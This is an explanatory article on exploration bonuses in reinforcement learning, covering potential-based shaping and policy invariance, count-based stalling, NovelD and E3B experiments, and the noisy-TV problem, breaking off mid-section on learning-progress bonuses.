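# Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning that change the optimal policy, and attempts to make them policy-invariant

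## What exploration bonuses are and when added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An exploration bonus is extra reward that the agent receives during training for reaching new, surprising or informative situations. Designers add it because many tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random may never find any. However, an agent that maximises the sum of task reward and bonuses may become good at collecting bonuses and poor at the task. Potential-based shaping, a form of added reward known since 1999, cannot cause this problem, and much of the work on making exploration bonuses safe starts from it.

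### The decision problem

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of landing in each state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state and action alone fix the odds of what comes next; how the agent got there makes no difference. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions in each state. An agent that follows a policy traces out a path through the states and receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on along it. Its discounted return is

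r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

so that with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps off is worth about 0.37 now.

Two functions measure how good a policy is. V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defines an optimal policy as one whose V is at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. Several policies can be optimal, and they all share the same V and Q. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest optimal Q. The theory below relies on the fact that only the ranking of actions within a state matters, not the size of their Q values.

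Rewards are sparse when almost every transition pays nothing. Suppose a door opens only after ten correct choices in a row, with four actions to choose from each time. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), and until the first success every policy it has tried has returned zero, which gives it no ground for preferring one to another. A bonus fills the gap. The agent now trains to maximise the expected value of

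(r₀ + βb₀) + γ(r₁ + βb₁) + γ²(r₂ + βb₂) + …

where r is the extrinsic reward (the reward of the task itself), b is the exploration bonus and β is the bonus weight. The designer still judges the finished policy by r alone.

### Four kinds of bonus

The oldest and simplest kind is the count bonus:

b = 1/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, so the first visit gives a bonus of 1 and the hundredth gives a bonus of 0.1.

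Counting breaks down when states are camera images or game screens, since the agent hardly ever sees the same one twice. Prediction-error curiosity replaces the count with surprise. Its best-known version is the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Up to a constant factor, and with the squared error that *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning based Low-Level Flight Control* (2023) writes out, the bonus is

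b = ½‖ê(s′) − e(s′)‖²

where e(s′) is a learned numerical summary of the next state and ê(s′) is what a second network predicted that summary would be, given the summary of the current state and the action.

Random network distillation (RND) drops the attempt to predict what the environment will do:

b = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The network f has fixed random weights. A second network, f̂, is trained to copy f's output on the states the agent visits, and its error stays large where it has had little training.

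Information gain pays for learning itself:

b = KL( p(θ | h, s, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) )

Here θ is a possible model of the environment, h is everything observed so far, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much the new transition has changed the agent's beliefs about which model is right.

### Added reward that misleads

Early attempts to add rewards by hand sometimes taught agents the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

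Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a numerical version of the bicycle example. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent that shuttles between two neighbouring states gains 1 on every round trip. Without discounting, its total reward grows without limit, whereas the goal gives 100 only once. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this. The designer can do this systematically by numbering the states along the route 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding, on each move, the new state's number minus the old one's. The round trip then gives −2, the same as with no added reward.

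### The theorem of 1999 and its proof

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this cure into a general result. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the extrinsic reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding this reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever values the designer chooses for Φ. This is policy invariance in the strict sense, and it holds even if the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities.

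The proof takes the discounted total of F along an arbitrary path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiply out the brackets. The first contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The second leaves +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on down the line, like the sections of a telescope sliding into one another. After N steps two terms are left:

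γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term with γ^N goes to zero as the path gets longer. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the state where the path began.

Now let the agent start in state s, take action a, and follow some policy from then on. Chance may send it down many different paths, but on each of them the added reward contributes −Φ(s). Writing Q′ for the value with the added reward and Q for the value without it, we get

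Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

This identity holds for every policy, including the optimal ones. The subtracted term does not contain a, so every action available in s loses the same amount. The ranking of the actions therefore does not change, and the best actions remain the best. Klassen notes that because the identity covers all policies, shaping of this form also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls short of the best by some amount with the added reward falls short by the same amount without it.

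As an example of the cancellation, let γ be 0.9, and let the agent start in a state A with potential 2, next to a state B with potential 5. If it stays in A forever, the added reward at each step is 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and the discounted total is −2. If it moves to B and stays there, it earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 for the move and 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 for each later step. The later steps contribute a discounted total of −4.5, so the overall total is again −2. Individual transitions may carry positive rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but the agent cannot increase the discounted total of the added reward by choosing one path over another.

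### A test for any added reward

The proof gives a test for any proposed bonus that doesn't require searching for a potential. A potential-based reward has the same discounted total along every path from a given state. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, call a reward with this property conservative, after the forces in physics whose work between two points does not depend on the route. They prove that for infinite paths, with γ below 1 and bounded rewards, every conservative reward is also potential-based. If every path from s has the same total, we can define Φ(s) as minus that total. The total from s is also the reward of the first step plus γ times the total from the next state, so −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the potential-based formula F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

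Comparing the total discounted bonus on two finite paths is a fair test only if the paths have the same starting state, final state and number of steps. The smallest useful case is a pair of two-step paths that go from one state to another through different intermediate states. If the totals differ, the bonus is not potential-based.

Some rewards with no obvious potential still leave the best policy unchanged. For example, a constant reward of c on every step, forever, adds the same total, c/(1 − γ), to every path, and it can be derived from the constant potential −c/(1 − γ). An exploration bonus adds different amounts to different paths. If an agent can enter either a corridor it has walked a hundred times or one it has never entered, the bonus is larger for the new corridor. Designers want this difference because it sends the agent there. The conflict with the theorem therefore comes from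 the purpose of exploration bonuses rather than careless design, and a better measure of novelty won't remove it as long as the bonus is meant to give some paths a higher total reward than others.

A potential-based reward can still influence how an agent explores. In the example with states A and B, the agent receives the 2.5 immediately, but the offsetting deductions come gradually later. An agent that has not yet learned about those deductions will be drawn towards B. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a potential that is high in promising states steers early exploration towards them, while a badly chosen one wastes the agent's time but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the added reward produces the same learning updates as starting the Q-values at the potential.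 Once the agent has learned the true value of each route, the added reward no longer affects which one it prefers.

### What the converse does and does not establish

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added reward F is not potential-based, then adding it changes the set of optimal policies for at least one choice of transition probabilities and extrinsic reward.

The equal-total test shows why. Suppose F totals 3 on one path and 1 on another, and the agent can choose between them. In a task whose extrinsic reward on each transition is minus one half of F, the paths total −1.5 and −0.5, so the second is better. Adding F changes the totals to 1.5 and 0.5, which makes the first path better. The same construction works for any F with unequal totals, as long as the agent has some control over which path it takes. But because the task is made up for the purpose, the construction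 doesn't establish whether F changes the best policy in a particular maze or game, and in many of them F may do no harm.

If F were an exact copy of the extrinsic reward, for instance, adding it would double every value without changing any ranking. A bonus can also be too small to matter. Suppose the weighted bonus is a fixed function of the transition and lies between 0 and 0.01. With γ = 0.99, it can add at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 to any return. If the best action in every state exceeds the next best in value by more than 1, the optimal policy stays the same. A low enough bonus weight is therefore safe, but in tasks with sparse rewards it may have to be very low. When a reward of 1 is a hundred steps away, wasting one step lowers the return by less than 0.004, and a very modest bonus can outweigh that. Designers who know more about the task's own values can also build rewards that preserve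 its optimal policies without having the potential-based form.

The original proof of the converse allowed for transitions between any two states, including transitions that no real environment permits. Jenner and colleagues show that ruling these out often does not make other kinds of added reward harmless. They fix a list of the transitions that could occur and assume only that, where a state could lead to two different successors, different actions could lead to each. Potential-based rewards with bounded potentials are then still the only additions that preserve the optimal policies in every environment consistent with the list, whatever the task reward. For example, if a designer knows that the agent moves one square at a time on a grid, but not where the walls are, no other kind of bonus is safe in general.

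### Episodes that end

In the proof above, the path never ends, so the term γ^N Φ(s_N) vanishes. Most training instead uses episodes that end at a goal, at a failure or at a time limit, after which the agent starts again. After N steps, the added reward has contributed γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the first term remains in the sum. The agent doesn't control the starting state, but its actions affect where the episode ends and therefore how large γ^N Φ(s_N) is.

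Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which this changes the optimal policy. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to a final state g₁ that gives no reward and has potential 1000. Another leads to a final state g₂ that gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. The agent should choose g₂. With the added reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), entering g₁ is worth 1000γ and entering g₂ is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers g₁ whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Almost all discount factors used in practice are far above that.

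Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The leftover term then disappears, the total is −Φ(s₀) on every path as before, and the two choices in the example are again worth 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no added reward on the last transition, but the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state, which the agent's actions also affect. With the final potential at zero, the added reward on the last transition is −Φ of the state the agent is leaving, which cancels the potential built up on the way. It is a large penalty if that state's potential is high and a positive reward if it is negative.

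The potential must be zero in the state where an episode ends, for that episode only. A time limit can end an episode in almost any state, and the same state keeps its ordinary potential when the agent only passes through it. Bahrpeyma adds that when a network learns the potential during training, the designer has to set the final potential to zero explicitly, because the learning process does not guarantee it.

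### Bonuses that change as the agent learns

Count bonuses, ICM, RND and information gain all depend on what the agent has seen so far, so the bonus for the same transition changes during training. These bonuses are therefore not functions of a single transition, as Forbes and colleagues observe of nearly all such bonuses, and the original theorem covers only added rewards that are. One can still freeze the counts or the networks at some moment and apply the equal-total test to the resulting reward. However, the agent never trains on that frozen reward for long, because each visit to a state changes the bonus for the next visit.

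## Visit-count bonuses and the incentive to delay

The count bonus is simple enough that one can work out by hand where it changes the best policy. Forbes and colleagues do so for DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any. To this they add

b = α/n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s since the episode began, including the present one, and α serves as the bonus weight. For counting purposes, the state consists of the agent's square and whether it holds the key. The direction it faces is left out, so an agent that turns left and right on one square keeps revisiting the same state. It collects α/2 for the second visit, α/3 for the third, and so on.

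### When waiting pays

Suppose the agent is one move from the goal, on a square that it has visited n times. If it moves now, it gets 1. If it waits t steps first, the goal is worth only γ^t, so the wait costs 1 − γ^t. Meanwhile it collects a bonus at each step: α/(n+1), then α/(n+2) discounted once, and so on. Waiting is therefore better than moving if

1 − γ^t < Σ αγ^t′/(n + t′ + 1), summed over t′ from 0 to t − 1

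If the agent waits one step on a square it has just entered (n = 1, t = 1), this reduces to 1 − γ < α/2. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the agent loses 0.005 by waiting and gains 0.0125, so it does better to wait. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it loses 0.01 and gains 0.0025, so it does better to move on. Forbes and colleagues trained agents at both settings and at a third, α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, where the agent also does better to wait.

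The agent gains by waiting one more step as long as α/(n+1) exceeds 1 − γ. At the first setting, the successive bonuses are 0.0125, 0.0083, 0.00625 and 0.005, so the best policy waits three steps, and a fourth makes no difference. Sparse rewards are awkward here because designers choose a γ close to 1 when the goal is far away, which also reduces the loss from delay. With no discounting, delay doesn't reduce the goal reward, and any positive α makes it best to enter the goal at the last moment the time limit allows.

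The inequality assumes that the agent is right beside the goal and can delay only by waiting in place. From k moves further back, the goal is worth γ^k, so a delay loses proportionally less of the goal's reward, although it also postpones the bonuses along the route. The agent may also be able to step onto a neighbouring square it has not visited, which earns the full α. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.015, for example, waiting one step beside the goal earns 0.0075 in bonus and loses 0.01 through discounting, but stepping onto an unvisited square and back earns 0.0224 and loses 0.0199. A weight too low to make waiting worthwhile may therefore still be high enough to make the agent delay.

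Finally, the inequality assumes that the reward for reaching the goal is 1 whenever the agent arrives. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) gives the default reward in MiniGrid, the collection that includes DoorKey, as 1 − 0.9t/T for arrival at step t of at most T. With DoorKey's limit of 640 steps, this would add about 0.0014 to the loss from each step of delay. At α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the loss would rise from 0.005 to about 0.0064, still only half the bonus for the first step of waiting.

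### Counts that reset and counts that last

The stalling persists with more training because n(s) resets to zero at the start of every episode. Episodic counts define a fixed decision problem whose state includes the visits made so far in the episode. The optimal policy for that problem includes stalling, and the agent gets closer to that policy as it learns better.

If the bonus is instead β/√n, where n is the number of visits over the whole of training, the agent eventually has no reason to wait beside the goal. With β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the bonus for waiting one step falls below the 0.005 lost to discounting once the agent has visited the square about 25 times. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) argue in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that exploration bonuses in general should fade to zero once the agent understands the environment, because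 a bonus that persists can bias the trained policy.

Designers still use episodic bonuses because many benchmarks draw a new map for every episode, and a lifelong record of visited squares is of little use for telling which parts of the current maze the agent has already searched. A lifelong bonus can also run out before the agent has found the goal.

### What a fading bonus can guarantee

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved a performance guarantee for an agent with a fading count bonus. For every state s and action a, their algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus) records the number of times n(s,a) the agent has taken a in s, the average reward it received and how frequently each next state followed. At each step, the algorithm treats these estimates as an exact model of the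 environment, adds β/√n(s,a) to each reward, computes the optimal policy for the modified model and takes that policy's action.

The bonus uses a square root because the average of n random samples typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If β is large enough, a bonus of that size makes it very likely that no action looks worse than it is. When the agent picks the action that looks best, either the action is about as good as it looks, or its count goes up and the overestimate shrinks.

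The resulting guarantee is called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the agent's policy from its current state is more than ε below the optimal value on only a limited number of steps. The limit is a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Strehl and Littman's limit grows with S and A on the order of S²A, ignoring logarithmic factors.

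This guarantee differs from policy invariance because, at any given moment, the best policy for reward plus bonus may differ from the best policy for the task. The theorem limits only how often this difference lowers the agent's expected return by more than ε. It doesn't limit how late those steps can occur, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment and will make mistakes when it gets there. It also doesn't count the lasting losses from irreversible errors. If the first move takes the agent through a one-way door into a region with little reward, the agent still counts as near-optimal as long as it acts near-optimally within that region. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, preserves the optimal policies exactly, but its theorem doesn't limit how long the agent takes to find one.

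The episodic bonus fails even by this looser standard. In every episode, the agent that waits three steps beside the goal loses 1 − 0.995³, or about 0.015, of task value, so for ε = 0.01 the number of poor steps grows without limit.

### A bonus that fades faster

A bonus that fades faster than 1/√n might protect the task better. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, studied the bonus β/(1 + n(s,a)), where n includes imaginary observations that represent the agent's prior beliefs. After 100 observations, this bonus has fallen to about 0.01β, while MBIE-EB's is still 0.1β.

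Kolter and Ng compare their agent with a different ideal, the Bayes-optimal policy, which starts from a probability distribution over possible environments and chooses each action to maximize expected total reward, taking into account what the agent would learn from it. This policy balances exploration against reward without any bonus, but nobody can compute it except in very restricted cases. The bonus is a substitute for the value of learning that takes little computation. In their model, one more observation changes the estimated transition probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, so the benefit of learning more shrinks at the same rate as the bonus.

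For an agent that plans H steps ahead with task rewards between 0 and 1, Kolter and Ng set β = 2H². They prove that with high probability the agent comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but roughly SAH⁶/ε² steps, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound grows more slowly with S than the PAC-MDP bounds do, but Kolter and Ng point out that the two results are not directly comparable because they measure the agent against different policies.

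The guarantee holds even when the bonus is large. For H = 10, β is 200, although ten steps of task reward can add up to at most 10. The bonus also never falls to zero. The algorithm stops updating its beliefs about an action after 4H³/ε observations, which is 40,000 for H = 10 and ε = 0.1. The bonus then stays at just under ε/(2H) per step, which is small enough for the theorem.

Kolter and Ng also show that the faster fading can end exploration before the agent finds the best policy. For any bonus that never exceeds β/n^p, with p greater than ½, there is some environment in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent falls short of the optimal policy by more than a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps. Their example has two slot machines. One pays a random amount, and the other pays a known, fixed amount slightly below the first machine's average. After some bad luck early on,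 the first machine looks worse than the second, and the bonus is already too small to make the agent try it again. A Bayes-optimal agent can get stuck in the same way, because it may expect further trials to lose more reward than they gain within its H steps.

### Why the guarantee does not scale

The proofs of both results assume a table with an entry for every state. An environment described by 100 on-off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, so a limit of order S²A on the number of poor steps is of no practical use. With camera images, exact counts stay near 1, so the bonus does not fade. The usual replacement, which Caron and colleagues mention, is a pseudo-count, derived from the probability a learned model assigns to an observation. But the proof assumes that n counts independent samples from the same transition, and a pseudo-count is not guaranteed to do so.

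Computation is a second obstacle. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) observe that repeatedly solving the internal model is too slow for large problems, and they offer faster versions of two such algorithms, including MBIE, with nearly the same bounds. Most agents built on neural networks have no internal model to solve. They add the bonus to the reward they receive and learn from the sum by trial and error. Nothing ensures that their value estimates stay optimistic in the way the proof requires, so the MBIE-EB theorem does not apply to them even when they use its β/√n bonus.

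### A mistaken proof for bonuses that depend only on the state

Bonuses that depend only on the state, and not on the action, are a large class, and they can change the set of optimal policies. Malomgré and Simoens (2025) claim to prove that they cannot, in an appendix to *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*. Their method rewards an agent for being in states that resemble those in an expert's demonstrations.

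The appendix correctly splits the value of a policy π into two parts, its value from the task reward and its value from the bonus:

V_total(π) = V_task(π) + V_bonus(π)

The appendix then argues that V_bonus cannot affect how policies rank because it is only an added term. This would follow if V_bonus were the same for every policy, as it is with potential-based shaping. But a policy determines which states the agent visits, and therefore how much bonus it collects, even if the bonus for each state doesn't depend on the action. The appendix itself notes that V_bonus depends on the states a policy visits. The 1999 theorem it cites in support does not cover a reward that is merely a function of the state.

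In a simple counterexample, the agent chooses between two options. The first gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. The second leads to a state where the agent can stay forever, with no task reward and a bonus of 0.1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted bonuses total 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the policy that maximizes the sum of task reward and bonus forgoes the task reward.

Malomgré and Simoens give a similar example of their own a page later, as a warning that agents may get stuck. Six states lie in a row, the first few give a bonus of 1 per visit, and the last ends the episode with a task reward of 10 and a final bonus of 1. At γ = 0.99, which they use in their experiments, moving back and forth between the first two states is worth 100, while going straight to the end is worth less than 15. An agent that finds the reward of 10 and returns to the early states is therefore maximising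 the return its designer specified, although they present the problem as a failure to explore. The body of the paper adds the condition that the bonus decays to zero during training. The decay can restore the task's optimal policies, and it would do so equally for a bonus that depended on actions.

### NovelD and E3B

Two newer bonuses extend counting to observations that are too complex for a table, and both reset at least part of their record each episode. NovelD, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks at first sight like potential-based shaping. It pays

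b = max( w(s′) − c·w(s), 0 ), but only on the first visit to s′ in the episode

where w is the lifelong novelty of a state as RND measures it, and c is a constant. Without the maximum and the first-visit rule, and with w held fixed, this would be potential-based for c = 1/γ, with the potential Φ = w/γ. The maximum removes the negative half. Moving from a familiar state to a novel one earns a bonus, and moving back costs nothing, which was also the flaw in the bicycle reward.

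With clipping, the bonus fails the equal-total test. Suppose c = 1, there is no discounting, and two routes lead from a state of novelty 1 to a state of novelty 3. The first passes through a state of novelty 5, and the second through a different state of novelty 1. The plain differences are +4 and −2 on the first route and 0 and +2 on the second, so both total 2. After clipping, the total bonus is 4 on the first route and 2 on the second, which gives the agent a reason to prefer the first. The first-visit rule stops the agent from repeating the trip within an episode, but the totals remain unequal.

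E3B (exploration via elliptical episodic bonuses), from Henaff and colleagues in 2022, pays

b = φ(o)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(o)

where φ(o) is a learned list of features of the present observation o. The matrix C is the sum of φφᵀ over all earlier observations in the episode, plus λ times the identity matrix. The bonus is high when the features point in a direction that the episode has not yet covered. In the special case where every state has a feature of its own, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, C simply counts visits, and the bonus is 1 divided by λ plus the number of earlier visits. For λ = 1 this is the episodic count bonus 1/n(s), with the same incentive to stall.

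Malegaonkar and colleagues note that neither bonus is potential-based. In August 2026 they published a test of both on tasks that require memory, using five kinds of neural network with memory and one without. In their main task, MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path to a goal it can see, and each step off the path sends it back to the start. In the sparse version only the goal pays, with a reward of 1. In a second version each step of progress along the path pays 0.1. They trained ten agents per combination for 20 million steps, with a bonus weight of 0.03, and measured how often the agents reached the goal late in training:

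| Network | Sparse, no bonus | Sparse, E3B | Sparse, NovelD | Progress, no bonus | Progress, E3B | Progress, NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
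| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With the sparse reward, both bonuses helped every network with memory, and helped two of them a great deal. With the progress reward, E3B lowered the success of four of the five networks, while NovelD did little harm and helped GatedDeltaNet. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to E3B giving a bonus at every step, which competes with a task reward that already guides the agent well.

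The size of the bonuses fits this explanation. In the sparse version, the weighted bonus averaged 0.021 per step for E3B and 0.002 for NovelD. With the discount factor of 0.995, delaying a goal worth 1 by one step reduces its discounted value by 0.005, which is well below E3B's average bonus and above NovelD's. But the experiment cannot show whether agents stalled, because it counts reaching the goal on the last permitted step as a success like any other. A lower success rate also does not prove that the optimal policy changed. The reward for a step of progress was about five times E3B's average bonus, and a bonus can disrupt learning without changing the optimal policy.

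A third version of MysteryPath keeps the sparse reward and subtracts 1/128 for every step off the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, since an agent can avoid falling. This is strictly true only when the path is already known, because an agent that has to find it must risk some falls. The penalties are small, however. The GatedDeltaNet agents trained with E3B fell about seven times per episode and lost about 0.05 in total, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Yet without a bonus, all six networks had a success rate of 0.00. The agents learned to stay on squares already found to be safe until time ran out, and in the runs for which the study reports a time of first success, they never reached the goal in 20 million steps.

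With either bonus, the agents with memory started moving again, and RetNet and GatedDeltaNet returned to success rates between 0.55 and 0.59. NovelD's average bonus was only about 0.3 times the penalty for a step off the path, so it cannot have worked by making the net reward for a fall positive. With a bonus, the logged runs first reached the goal within 10,000 steps, and the agents could then learn from the task reward.

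## The noisy TV: bonuses that pay for randomness

A lifelong count bonus fades because each visit raises the count, whatever the agent observes there, but a bonus for prediction error fades only if the agent's predictions improve. When the outcome of an action is random, experience can't make it predictable, so the agent can keep collecting the bonus indefinitely. Researchers call such a source of bonus a noisy TV, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and stays to watch.

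*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces both artificial curiosity and the noisy-TV problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991. He first used prediction error as the reward, but random environments trapped the agent, so he changed the reward to count only errors that shrink over time. Plain prediction error became popular again in 2017 with ICM, whose learned features were supposed to leave out whatever the agent could not affect.

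### A television in a maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the noisy-TV thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. They had not seen the effect in the games, so they built an environment to produce it.

Burda and colleagues started with a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent begins in the room furthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while those that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the TV to a random channel.

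They tested two ways of summarising the camera image before predicting the next one: inverse-dynamics features, which ICM learns, and random features, which come from a network whose weights stay at their random starting values. With both, the TV slowed learning drastically, though in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

Burda and colleagues report this as learning curves of the task reward and do not say how long the agents spent changing channels. The experiment therefore shows that a TV can ruin the benefit of a curiosity bonus, but not whether watching the TV maximized the sum of reward and bonus or only slowed the search for a better policy.

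### Why the bonus does not fade

Take a single number y in the summary of the next state. Write it as m + ε, where m is its average after the action in question and ε is a random deviation with mean zero and variance v. If the model predicts ŷ, the expected squared error is

E(y − ŷ)² = (m − ŷ)² + v

The cross term, 2(m − ŷ)E(ε), is zero because the model predicts before ε is drawn. The first part of the sum is the model's own error, which learning can remove, and the second is a property of the environment.

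Suppose a pixel of the TV is 0 or 1 with equal odds, so m is 0.5 and v is 0.25. If a model predicts the average of the n values it has seen, its expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25/n. The error is 0.5 after one observation and 0.2525 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.25. For a pixel that is always 1, the error is zero from the second observation on.

Burda and colleagues define the bonus more generally as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened; squared error is a special case. A perfect model still leaves an expected bonus equal to the entropy of the transition, a measure of how random it is, so an agent that maximises the bonus seeks out the most random transitions it can find.

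Once the model has learned what it can, the expected bonus stays constant, so we can calculate its effect on the best policy directly. If an agent with a TV in view is one move from a goal that is worth 1 and ends the episode, it can earn βv/(1 − γ) by changing channels forever. For β = 0.05, v = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, this is 1.25, so the best policy never enters the goal. The general condition is βv > 1 − γ, which resembles the condition for waiting beside the goal under a count bonus. But here the agent waits forever even if the bonus is lifelong, because the bonus doesn't shrink as a count rises.

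Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can fall into the same trap without true randomness if its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple for what it has to predict, or it sees only part of the state. A shuffled deck, for example, has a fixed order, but an agent that can't see the order gets a prediction error from every card it turns over.

### Noise that the agent controls

ICM learns its features by training a network to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations, given the features of both. This favours features that contain information about the agent's actions. A TV that flickers on its own doesn't help the network infer the action, so the features can leave it out, in which case the flicker adds nothing to the prediction error.

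A remote control changes this, because a new picture on the screen is now the best evidence that the agent pressed the button. The network summarises each observation separately, so its features must differ between pictures for it to detect a change. The next picture is still random, so the prediction error again cannot fall to zero. The method filters out what the agent cannot affect, but the agent can affect the channel. Burda and colleagues also warn that inverse-dynamics features may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately influence.

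Random features have no such filter, and the picture enters them whether or not the agent holds the remote.

RND avoids part of the problem because its network is trained to match a fixed function of the current observation, so the target is not random even when the observation is unpredictable. A TV with thirty still pictures stops giving a bonus once the network has been trained on each of them enough. But if every picture is new, the network has never been trained on the current one, and the bonus may not fade.

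### Subtracting the noise

Since the expected error is the model's own error plus v, one remedy is to estimate v and subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do this with a network that has two outputs, a prediction ŝ of the next observation and an estimate σ̂² of how much the observation varies around that prediction. They call the resulting agents aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs), "aleatoric" being the technical word for uncertainty that more data cannot remove. The network minimises

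(s − ŝ)²/(2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

The first term lets the network excuse a large error by claiming a large variance, and the second charges it for doing so. With λ = 1, the best value of σ̂² is the expected squared error itself. The bonus is the average over all components of the observation of

(s − ŝ)² − ησ̂²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. With η = 1 and both outputs correct, the bonus for watching the TV averages zero.

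The method depends on an accurate variance estimate. If σ̂² is 10 per cent too low, the TV still gives a tenth of its former bonus at every step. The estimate can also be too high, because the variance output fits whatever error exists at the moment, including error that further learning would remove. The network may then treat a transition as noise when it is only hard to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues use λ to limit how much variance the network predicts.

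They first tested AMA on pairs of handwritten digits. Each image of a 0 was followed by the same image, and each image of a 1 by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction network kept giving much larger bonuses for the random pairs, while AMA's network came to give equal bonuses for both kinds. They then trained agents in MiniGrid mazes of four and six rooms and counted the distinct states visited. Without a TV, AMA explored about as well as ordinary curiosity. With a TV that the agent could control, only AMA explored much of the maze.

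### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's remedy of rewarding improvement has returned in Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, under the name learning progress monitoring (LPM). The agent retrains its prediction model at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns to predict how large the previous model's error would have been for a given observation and action. The bonus is

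expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

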